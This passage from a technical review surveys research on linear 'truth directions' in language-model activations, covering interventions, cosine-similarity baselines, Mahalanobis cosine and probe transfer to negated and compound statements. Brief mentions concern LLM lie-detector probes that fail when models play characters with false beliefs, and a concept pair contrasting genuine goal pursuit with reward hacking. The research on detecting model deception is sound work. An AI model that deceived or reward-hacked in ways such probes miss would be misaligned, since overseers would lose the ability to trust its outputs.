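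The NIE can exceed 1, and the December 2023 version reports 1.41 for LLaMA-13B. Before this intervention, the model answered TRUE to true statements with an average probability of 77%. Afterwards, it answered FALSE to them with 92%. That version also describes a variant that shifts the activations only at layer 10 and multiplies the direction by whatever factor works best. For directions from the cities set, the best factor was 4 or 6 for difference of means and 14 or 15 for logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark read a large factor as a sign that a direction is only partly aligned with the one the model uses.

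The interventions are the paper's best evidence that a direction learned from statements about cities affects the model's answers about translations. They don't show that the direction represents only truth, especially since, puzzlingly, a direction learned from the probable and improbable text also changed the answers.

Even when one direction has a strong effect, there may be others. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) tested five models from the Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on the cities set and two similar ones. They asked the models to judge each statement with "Yes" or "No" and used optimization to search for directions that would change the answer. Intervening on a single direction switched 98.6% to 100% of the answers. They then looked for up to five directions at right angles to one another and tested random mixtures of them. With five directions, the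 mixtures still switched 97.3% to 100% of the answers in the three larger models, but only 65.3% and 27.1% in the two smallest.

Two directions with a cosine of 0 can therefore have much the same effect on a model's answers. But the optimization rewarded any direction that turned "No" into "Yes" when added and "Yes" into "No" when removed, so some of the directions Yu and colleagues found may control the choice of word rather than the model's judgement. This is less of a concern for Marks and Tegmark's directions, because they extracted them from statements with no question to answer and added them where the statement ends rather than where the model answers.

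### Three explanations for the misaligned axes

In the December 2023 version, a dataset's "naive truth direction" is the direction along which its true and false statements separate. The naive truth directions of two datasets could be aligned, orthogonal (at right angles) or antipodal (pointing in opposite directions). Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations.

- **The model has no truth feature.** Each naive truth direction reflects some other feature that happens to go with truth in that dataset.
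- **The model has several truth features.** It represents the truth of plain statements, negated statements and comparisons separately, along different directions.
- **The model has one truth feature, but other features interfere.** Some of these features go with truth in one dataset and against it in another, which pulls the naive truth directions apart. Marks and Tegmark call this "misalignment from correlational inconsistency".

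A plausible interfering feature is close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China". Statements that name an associated city and country are true in the plain cities set but false in the negated set.

The effect on the cosine is easy to work out. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points along truth, and v a vector of length 1 at right angles to it that points along association. Suppose that true statements lie at +t along u and false ones at −t. Statements about an associated pair lie at +a along v, and the rest at −a. We can now calculate the average activations:

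- In the plain set, true statements average tu + av and false ones −tu − av. The difference of means is 2(tu + av).
- In the negated set, true statements average tu − av and false ones −tu + av. The difference of means is 2(tu − av).

The cosine between the two differences is

(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

If truth is three times as strong as association (t = 3, a = 1), the cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. If they are equally strong, it is 0. If association is three times as strong (t = 1, a = 3), it is −0.8. The model has the same truth direction, u, in all three cases.

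The calculation also predicts that a difference-of-means probe from the plain set will rank negated statements correctly on average when t is larger than a, fail to rank them when the two are equal, and rank them backwards when a is larger. This holds even if u and v aren't at right angles. If they overlap, the cosine moves further from zero, but its sign still depends only on which feature is stronger.

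If researchers extract one direction from both datasets together, and the datasets are equally large, association cancels out and the difference of means is 2tu, which points along truth alone. This suggests a way to test the explanations, because a cosine near 0 is consistent with both. It could come from two separate truth features at right angles, or from one truth feature and an equally strong association feature.

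If the model has separate truth features for plain and negated statements, the combined direction is an average of the two and contains only half as much of the feature for plain statements as the direction from the plain set. It should then be less effective when added to plain statements about Spanish words. If the model has a single truth feature, the combined direction contains as much of it as the direction from the plain set does, and no association.

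In the December 2023 version, adding negated statements about cities to the training data made the interventions stronger in all eight comparisons (two models, two methods and two directions of change). For difference of means in LLaMA-2-13B, the NIE rose from 0.77 to 0.85 for false statements and from 0.81 to 0.95 for true ones. For logistic regression, it rose from 0.21 to 0.37 for false statements and from 0.24 to 0.69 for true ones. Marks and Tegmark took this as evidence for a single truth feature with interference.

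The result counts against separate truth features. It fits the simple version of the interference account less neatly. In that account, the plain and combined directions contain the same amount of truth, so they should work equally well unless the extra push along association disturbs the answer. Interference would also explain why probes trained on both datasets did slightly worse on other plain statements, where association is a useful clue that the combined training removes. Marks and Tegmark wrote that they remained uncertain which explanation is right.

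### Changes across layers and model sizes

The balance between truth and association seems to shift as a model processes a statement. In LLaMA-13B, the activations at layer 6 did not separate true from false statements. At layer 8, the naive truth directions of cities and negated cities were antipodal, and by layer 10 they were orthogonal. The translations and their negations also separated over the layers. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the strongest feature at layer 8 was one that correlates positively with truth in the plain set and negatively in the negated set. By layer 10, a truth feature had appeared as the second component. In the formula, this corresponds to t growing from almost zero, where the cosine is near −1, to about the size of a, where the cosine is near 0.

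If truth kept growing, the cosine would become positive. A newer model seems to reach that stage. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic regression probes on the plain cities set at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true from false plain statements almost perfectly. On the negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both datasets.

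Poulis and colleagues also measured how much truth-related variation lies along a direction that flips under negation, and how much lies along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 for the flipping direction and 0.1 for the stable one. At layer 12, both were about 0.33, and in the middle layers the stable direction had the larger share. The interference account predicts this order. Someone who compared the two datasets at a single layer of this model could conclude that the directions are opposed, unrelated or shared, depending on the layer.

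It is less clear why something like association should come first. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer on short sequences that named two subjects, each followed by an attribute. In each sequence, the attributes were either both correct or both random. The model first memorized which attribute belongs to which subject. Later in training, it began to separate true from false sequences linearly, which helped it adjust its confidence when predicting the second attribute.

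The separation came from comparing the attribute the model predicted with the one that appeared. In this simplified setting, a statement is true if its attribute is the one that usually follows the subject, so truth and association are the same. The training data contained no sentences with "not", which would require a further step. The experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues therefore shows how a model could learn an association feature that looks like truth on plain statements, but not that the early layers of large models work this way.

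Model size may have a similar effect to depth. In the LLaMA-2 family, truth probes generalized better in the larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, separate plots of the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements resembled those for the 13-billion-parameter model, but a joint plot looked degenerate. Marks and Tegmark proposed that small models mainly represent surface features of the text, while larger ones also represent more abstract features such as truth. Models in between may represent something like close association or accurate recall of facts. Probes for such a feature would work within some datasets but fail to transfer to others. Size can't fully explain the differences between models, since Llama-3.1-8B has far fewer parameters than LLaMA-2-13B and its probes transfer from plain to negated statements about cities.

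### Stated limits

Marks and Tegmark list other limits besides their inability to tell truth from common belief. In the December 2023 version, they note that many of the training sets did not determine where a probe should put the cut-off between true and false, and they leave finding a reliable cut-off to later work. They tested only LLaMA models. The later experiments on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 cover more model families, but none of those models has more than 14 billion parameters.

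Marks and Tegmark also use "truth" narrowly, to mean the truth or falsehood of a declarative statement. This excludes correct answers to questions, false statements made on request, and dishonest expressions of opinion, such as "I like that plan" from someone who dislikes it. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, they count the reply as compliance. Their experiments don't test what a truth direction would do in such a case.

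## What does the cosine between two directions measure?

For two vectors u and v with d coordinates each, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. The sum in the numerator is the inner product of the two vectors, also written uᵀv. Because of the division by the lengths, the result depends only on where the vectors point, and doubling a steering vector leaves its cosines unchanged. The square of the cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, this share is 9%, and the other 91% is at right angles.

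Whether a cosine of 0.3 is high or low depends on the cosine that unrelated directions would have and the highest cosine that two measurements of the same direction could reach.

### Chance

Two random directions often point roughly the same way in two dimensions, but almost never in thousands of dimensions. Suppose v is a random vector of length 1, and we rotate the space so that u lies along the first axis. The cosine between u and v is then v's first coordinate. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is positive as often as negative, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

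Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.011. A cosine of 0.3 is 27 standard deviations above that mean, even though the angle between the directions is about 73 degrees.

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used this baseline for three models that generate both text and images. For each concept, they extracted one direction from sentences and another from images, and counted the cosine between them as above chance if it exceeded two standard deviations, or roughly 0.03. In the middle layers of one of the models, UniAR, the cosine was 0.47 for happy–sad and −0.02 for small–large.

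The baseline is lenient because activations vary mostly along relatively few directions, and vectors extracted from them tend to lie in the space those directions span. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimated that their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Random directions in a 100-dimensional space have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cosine of 0.3 would be only three standard deviations from zero. A stricter baseline would use the same activations and extraction method, but with shuffled labels or unrelated concepts.

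Directions that share a comparison class also have a higher cosine by default. Suppose researchers compute one direction as a − c and another as b − c, where a, b and c are the average activations for honest, kind and neutral texts, respectively. Even if a, b and c are equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, because both contain −c.

### Noise

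Two estimates of the same direction rarely have a cosine of 1, because each comes from a limited sample. In a split-half check, researchers divide the examples at random into two halves, extract a direction from each and calculate the cosine between them to see how close it is to 1.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, made this kind of comparison for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, and used the difference of means as the direction. The ranges below cover the models they tested:

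| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 (halves of the full set) | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories per side, a direction is already a good classifier but still a poor estimate of where the concept's direction lies.

A simple model explains most of these numbers. Suppose that each measured direction is the true vector g plus a random error e. In a space with many dimensions, independent errors are nearly at right angles to g and to each other, so the cosine between two measurements is about

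r = |g|² / (|g|² + |e|²)

Doubling the number of stories halves |e|². If r is 0.39 to 0.47 with eight stories, the formula predicts 0.91 to 0.93 with 128, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues found. For 500 stories it predicts about 0.98, slightly below the observed value.

Under the same model, noise lowers the cosine measured between settings. If the true directions in two settings have a cosine of ρ, and repeated measurements have a cosine of r₁ within the first setting and r₂ within the second, the measured cosine between settings should be about ρ√(r₁r₂). If the true directions were identical and each was measured with eight stories per side, the measured cosine would be about 0.43. A measured cosine of 0.3 would then suggest a true cosine of about 0.3/0.43 = 0.7. With 500 stories per side, a measured cosine of 0.3 would suggest a true cosine very close to 0.3.

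Split-half checks slightly understate r, because each half contains only half the data. If the directions from the two halves have a cosine of h, directions from two full-size datasets should have a cosine of 2h/(1 + h).

This correction can rule out noise as the reason for a low cosine. For most of the directions that Zeng and colleagues extracted, the two halves of the data gave directions with a cosine of 0.91 or more. The exceptions were the emotion and left–right directions from images in two of the models, where the cosines were between 0.45 and 0.84. In Emu3.5, one of these two models, the emotion directions from text and from images had a cosine of only 0.09. In the worst case, the cosine between halves is 0.45 for images and 0.91 for text, so repeated measurements on the full amount of data would have cosines of 0.62 and 0.95. The highest cosine to expect between text and images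 is then √(0.62 × 0.95) = 0.77, and correcting for noise raises 0.09 only to about 0.12.

A split-half check can't detect an error that both halves share. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, they will be longer in both halves, and both directions will reflect length as well as truth. The format of a text also affects the cosine slightly. Scherbakov and colleagues fed the same stories to Qwen3-8B in five formats, including bare text, a user's message and the model's own reply. Most average cosines between formats were between 0.92 and 0.97, so a cosine of 0.95 between two settings may reflect only a change of format.

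### Activations with a common mean

Cosines between activations, rather than between differences of activations, are often high regardless of concept, because a model's activations tend to point in broadly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. In UniAR's middle layers, Zeng and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.75 between two random text activations and 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation.

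Suppose each activation is the sum of a mean m, which all activations share, and an individual part at right angles to m. A cosine of 0.75 between two unrelated activations then means m has three times the squared length of the individual part. Averaging raises the cosine further, because the individual parts partly cancel while m stays the same. If "happy" were represented by the average activation over 100 happy sentences and "taxes" by the average over 100 sentences about taxes, the cosine between the two averages could be above 0.99 even if the model represented the two concepts quite differently.

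The usual remedy is to centre the activations by subtracting their overall mean. After Zeng and colleagues rescaled all activations to length 1 and centred them, the cosine fell to 0.17 between random text activations and to −0.17 between text and image activations. The second value is negative because they subtracted the midpoint between the average text activation and the average image activation, which puts the two kinds on opposite sides of the origin. A difference of means needs no centring, because any vector added to every activation cancels in the subtraction.

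### The choice of inner product

The calculations above all use the ordinary, or Euclidean, inner product, which gives every coordinate the same weight. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers need an inner product only to compare directions by angle, not to compute a difference of means. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue that nothing in a language model's training makes the Euclidean inner product the right one.

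Their argument concerns the last step of the computation. The model has an unembedding vector γ for every token in its vocabulary. It computes the inner product λᵀγ of each vector with the final activation λ, and tokens with higher products are more probable. If we replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix, each product stays the same, and so does every probability.

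However, the angles between directions change. If A is [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the unembedding directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71. The training objective depends only on the model's probabilities, so training can't select one version over the other.

Yao and colleagues apply similar reasoning inside the model. An attention head weights earlier tokens using the inner product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Transforming the queries and keys in opposite ways can change the cosine between two keys without changing what the model computes, so that cosine is not a property of the computation. The transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, where most truth directions come from, so it gives no reason to reject cosines there.

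Park and colleagues propose a replacement, which they call the causal inner product. Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary freely of each other. Language and gender are an example, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The causal inner product of two such concepts should be zero. To find a formula, Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says nothing about the value of a separable one. Knowing that the word is French, for example, doesn't help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They arrive at

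⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The assumptions leave d scale factors undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to 1, and say that they have no principle for choosing them.

They tested the formula on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using directions for 27 concepts computed from pairs of words. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, and the larger cosines were mainly between related concepts, such as different verb forms. The formula also converts a probe direction into a steering direction. Multiplying the male–female direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gave a steering vector that made "queen" the most probable word after "Long live the" and left the relative probability of "king" and "King" unchanged.

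In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that the orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Using the inverse covariance has the same effect as rescaling the unembedding vectors so that they spread equally in every direction. When vectors are spread this way in 4,096 dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal by chance. The small cosines are therefore weak evidence that the causal inner product captures the structure of language, although the steering result supports it more directly.

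The causal inner product is hard to apply to truth, partly because it requires pairs of single words that differ only in the concept. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single word in it makes it so. Even a simple pair like "king" and "queen" can be ambiguous, since the words also name neighbouring playing cards. Park and colleagues also define their product for the output layer and leave the intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for truth directions, to later work.

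*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) develops a different non-Euclidean geometry, also for the output layer. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an inner product for internal activations, under which the basic units that make up those activations are orthogonal by definition.

### The Mahalanobis cosine

Ying and colleagues take the weights from the data on which they test the probes. For two probe directions w_A and w_B, they define the Mahalanobis cosine as

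cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, with both classes taken together. If the data vary equally in all directions, this is the ordinary cosine. Otherwise, directions with more variation count for more. Two probes may differ a great deal along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, but that difference barely affects how they classify anything.

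Ying and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B, tested each probe on the other datasets, and compared its AUROC with the two cosines. A linear fit predicted AUROC from the Mahalanobis cosine with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Most of the ordinary cosines were near zero, whether the probe transferred almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99) or barely (AUROC 0.60).

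A two-dimensional example shows how far the two cosines can diverge. Suppose that the variance of the test data is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and that the coordinates are uncorrelated. Take the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is

(1×1 − 3×3) / (√10 × √10) = −0.8

so they point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is

(100×1×1 − 1×3×3) / (100×1 + 1×9) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

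For an activation (x₁, x₂), the first probe's score is x₁ + 3x₂ and the second's is x₁ − 3x₂. Both scores mostly follow x₁, because a typical x₁ is ten times as large in magnitude as a typical x₂. For example, the activation (10, 1) gets 13 from the first probe and 7 from the second, and (−10, 1) gets −7 and −13.

Conversely, on the same data, the probes (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98 but a Mahalanobis cosine of exactly 0.

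### A correlation between scores

The Mahalanobis cosine of two probes, cos_Σ, is the correlation between their scores on the test data. The score of probe A on an activation x is w_Aᵀx. Over the test data, the variance of this score is w_AᵀΣw_A, and its covariance with the score of probe B is w_AᵀΣw_B. The correlation between two quantities is their covariance divided by the square root of the product of their variances, and substituting these expressions gives the formula for cos_Σ.

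In the example, x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂ have a covariance of 100 − 9 = 91 and a variance of 109 each, so their correlation is 91/109.

The same two probes can therefore have different Mahalanobis cosines on different data. If the variances in the example are swapped, so that the second coordinate has variance 100, the cosine changes from 0.83 to (1 − 900)/(1 + 900) = −0.998. For the same reason, the cosine for transfer from cities to arithmetic, which uses the covariance of the arithmetic data, can differ from the cosine for transfer from arithmetic to cities.

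### Why it predicts transfer

To predict how a probe will transfer, researchers compare it with a reference probe trained on the target dataset. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) worked out why the relationship with AUROC is so close to a straight line. They assume that the two classes are equally large and that the scores within each class follow a bell curve. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Then

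AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes is

cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

Both quantities rise with s and then level off, at similar rates. Plotted against each other, they stay close to a line with a slope of 1/√π, or about 0.56:

| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine | 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine |
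|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The correlation identity explains the close fit to AUROC more intuitively. The scores of a nearly perfect reference probe carry almost the same information as the labels. Correlating the transferred probe's scores with them is therefore nearly the same as correlating with the labels, which also measures how well the transferred probe separates the classes. The close fit is thus largely built in. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation requires labelled examples from the target dataset, and anyone who has those can also measure the transfer directly.

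The results still show how badly the ordinary cosine can predict transfer. Ying and colleagues tested eight combinations of model, layer and subject, using 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. They calculated the cosines on one half of each target dataset and the AUROC on the other. R² was at least 0.93 for the Mahalanobis cosine in every case. For the ordinary cosine it ranged from 0.06, on the general language tasks, to 0.72.

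The fit depends on how researchers calculate the Mahalanobis cosine. R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79 when Ying and colleagues used a difference of means as the reference direction, since that usually isn't the direction that best separates the classes. R² was 0.83 when they used only the covariance within each class. When they kept each coordinate's variance but ignored correlations between coordinates, it was 0.44 on the truthfulness data and almost zero on the general language tasks. In simulations, the fit was also worse when one class was much larger than the other or when even the best probe separated the classes poorly.

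The correlation between two probes' scores measures how similarly they score a particular set of activations. It can be well below 1 even if the model represents truth identically in both settings, as in the earlier example of datasets A and B. The ordinary cosine between the two logistic regression probes was 0.22. Their Mahalanobis cosine on dataset B was 0.56, which fits the mediocre AUROC of 0.77 that A's probe reached on B.

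The correlation can also be high when two probes read different features. In the earlier example, the truth direction and the association direction are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is always 0. On plain statements about cities, the two features coincide, so if nothing else varies, the two probes' scores are perfectly correlated and their Mahalanobis cosine is 1. On the negated statements, their Mahalanobis cosine is −1. All of these numbers can be calculated without looking at the model's answers, so they can't be used to tell which feature the model uses when it answers a question.

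## Does a truth direction carry over to negated and logically complex statements?

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but leaves nearly all of its words in place, so negation is an easy way to test whether a probe follows truth or only something that usually goes with it. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this in June 2023 on LLaMA-30B, a Meta model with 60 layers. They trained small neural networks, as Azaria and Mitchell had done, on statements about several topics and tested them on a topic left out of training. Accuracy on plain scientific facts was between 81% and 83%, depending on the layer. Accuracy on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", was between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

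More training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies and the plain version of every scientific fact, but the new probes were still only 53% to 60% accurate on the negated facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a correlate of truth. One of their candidates, "true and contains no negation", doesn't explain the 37% accuracy, because a probe for that feature would classify every negated statement as false and be right half the time. To score 37%, a probe has to label false negated statements true more often than it does true ones. A probe for closely associated words would do this, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are still associated in the false statement "The earth does not orbit the sun".

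Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann paired each plain statement with its negation. The trained probes kept both of the method's penalties close to zero, yet their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, they gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting the average activation of each group is supposed to prevent this, but it did not here.

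Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They disagree with some critics who argue that a system trained only to predict the next token can't be sensitive to truth, because keeping track of what is true may help it predict tokens. Whether models do this is an empirical question, which these probes could not answer. Levinstein and Herrmann hold that a pattern of activations must meet three conditions to represent truth. It must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

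### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, separates true from false statements of both kinds. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, also separates them, but true and false change sides when the statement contains a negation. Together the two directions span a plane. In this account, an activation is approximately

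a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Affirmative statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. As with truth and association in the data of Marks and Tegmark, the sign of the cosine between these two directions depends on which component is larger.

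The product τp is 1 for true affirmative statements and for false negated ones. In the cities data, those are exactly the statements that pair a city with its own country, such as "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China". On these sentences, a direction for polarity-sensitive truth would be the same as a direction for association. The formula describes where the activations lie, but we can't tell from it which of the two properties the model computed.

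Bürger and colleagues named their probe TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. They estimate t_G from labelled affirmative and negated statements on several topics, and learn a second direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences. They then project each activation onto both directions and use logistic regression on the two projections to classify the statement as true or false. Including the second projection allows a different cut-off for negated sentences.

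The probe classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. Bürger and colleagues report that it did equally well on 52 scenarios in which the model itself produced truthful or false answers after some context. In an earlier version of the work, the probe's accuracy on these scenarios was 95%, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The two-dimensional structure appeared in LLaMA-2-13B, two versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma-7B.

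In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G was a basic feature of the model or a mixture of narrower ones, in which case the probe might fail on, say, French text. Bürger replied that they could not rule this out. The direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and sentences ending in other punctuation, but Bürger agreed that confidence would require many more such tests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-authored, later found that many of eight earlier probes failed when models played characters with false beliefs. It called for training data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts.

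The two-direction account also affects comparisons between topics, because a direction extracted only from affirmative statements is t_G + t_P. The directions for two topics can therefore have a high cosine only because they share t_P, just as they can if true and false statements differ in length in the same way in both datasets. Including as many negated statements as affirmative ones in each dataset would remove t_P from the comparison.

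### Stronger models

Bürger and colleagues changed the probe, whereas Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the inconsistency lies in the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negations of those statements, repeating this for six topics and eight Llama models. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

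| Model | Topics with successful transfer to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

In the stronger models, starting with Llama-2-13B-Chat, the choice of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues concluded that simple probes are good enough when a model has a consistent truth direction, and that less capable models lack one. To check that the probes weren't creating this structure, they also tested a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Probes trained and tested on statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 in that copy, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

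The trend fits the idea that t_G grows relative to t_P as models improve. But even an AUROC of 0.55 would count as a success, so success shows only that the general direction, t_G, outweighs t_P, which may still be present.

Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their main experiments partly because they expected it to have little advantage in stronger models, where the direction for affirmative statements is closer to the general truth direction. Their other reason was that TTPD's outputs resembled those of the difference-of-means probe when they tested both on Llama-3.1-8B with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

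The first reason follows from their results on negation, though the direct comparison with TTPD comes from the 8-billion-parameter model, not the strongest one. The second is weaker evidence because they trained the probes for this comparison on affirmative and negated statements together. When the two kinds are equally common, t_P cancels out of the difference of means, leaving 2t_G. The two probes should then behave alike even in a model with a large polarity-sensitive component. BoolQ also doesn't test negated statements, where TTPD should have an advantage.

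### The choice of layer

Bao and colleagues tested each model only at the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. The choice of layer can greatly affect the result. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes ranked false negated statements above true ones, but in the middle layers they ranked them correctly.

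Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the plane found by Bürger and colleagues as a stage in the model's processing. Bürger and colleagues examined layer 12, where t_G and t_P are about equally strong, and by layer 16 t_P is fading. Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 for their two 8-billion-parameter models, so the failures on two of the six topics might have disappeared a few layers later. The same could be true of Llama-2-7B, which they also tested at layer 12 of 32. A weak model may reach the stage at which t_G dominates only in later layers, or never, and testing a single layer can't establish which.

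Truth directions also change with depth. For the simple factual tasks, Poulis and colleagues found that probes from early layers point in different directions, while those from late layers are much more alike, with a sharp change in the middle. The cosine similarity between a layer 8 direction from one study and a layer 20 direction from another would therefore reflect both this change and any difference between the datasets. Matching the layer number isn't always enough, because the tasks reach their best separation at different layers. Probes for arithmetic became accurate at much later layers than probes for facts.

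### And, or, and exactly two

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. They did better with "and" than with "or" on statements about animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Probes again did better in more capable models.

A model could produce this ranking without working out what "and" and "or" mean. Suppose that an activation's projection onto the truth direction reflects only how many of the statement's two halves are true. A statement with "and" is true when that number is 2, and a statement with "or" is true when it is 1 or 2. Within each type, every true statement would then score above every false one. The AUROC would be 1 for both types, even though they need different cut-offs, because AUROC does not depend on the cut-off.

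This shortcut doesn't work for statements about exact numbers, because a list can contain too many matches as well as too few. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on plain statements about cities worked well on negated statements and on statements with "and" at layer 25, but transferred poorly to these lists. Probes trained on the lists themselves reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained some information about whether the count was right.

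Training on shorter lists didn't help. When a list has two cities and the sentence says that exactly two are in France, checking both cities is enough, and a probe can separate true from false almost perfectly. Such a probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. In a follow-up experiment, most of the drop in accuracy came with the third city, and the fourth and fifth made little difference.

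Results for arithmetic were similar. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the plain, negated and joined statements about cities. It did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two operations also did poorly on three, with an AUROC below 0.65. As measured by these probes, one-step arithmetic shares more with simple facts than with longer arithmetic, so the boundary isn't simply between facts and numbers.

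These failures may have occurred because the models couldn't solve the problems. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers, and if a model can't evaluate "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" in one pass, it has no truth value for a probe to find. Longer problems also make longer sentences, so difficulty and length rise together. All four models they tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

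### Asking whether the statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the word "Answer:" after it. The resulting directions for plain, negated and joined statements about cities were almost orthogonal to those extracted without a question. Directions extracted with differently worded questions were close to one another.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the question but removed the final "Answer:", and the direction was again close to the original. The shift seems to depend on the model being about to answer, rather than on its having read a question. Replacing the question with an irrelevant sentence but keeping "Answer:" also lowered the cosine, though by less than using the question and "Answer:" together. At that last token, the activation may contain both the answer the model is about to give and its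 assessment of the statement.

Transfer between tasks improved despite the low cosines. With a question in the prompt, the average AUROC of probes trained on one-step arithmetic and tested on the statements about cities rose from 0.96 to 1.0. Probes for two-step arithmetic, which had transferred weakly before, reached 0.96. Directions can thus change a lot between two prompts while agreeing better with one another within each prompt. Because these directions are logistic regression weights, part of the change may also reflect a change in variation unrelated to truth, which the prompt affects too.

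### True, false and neither

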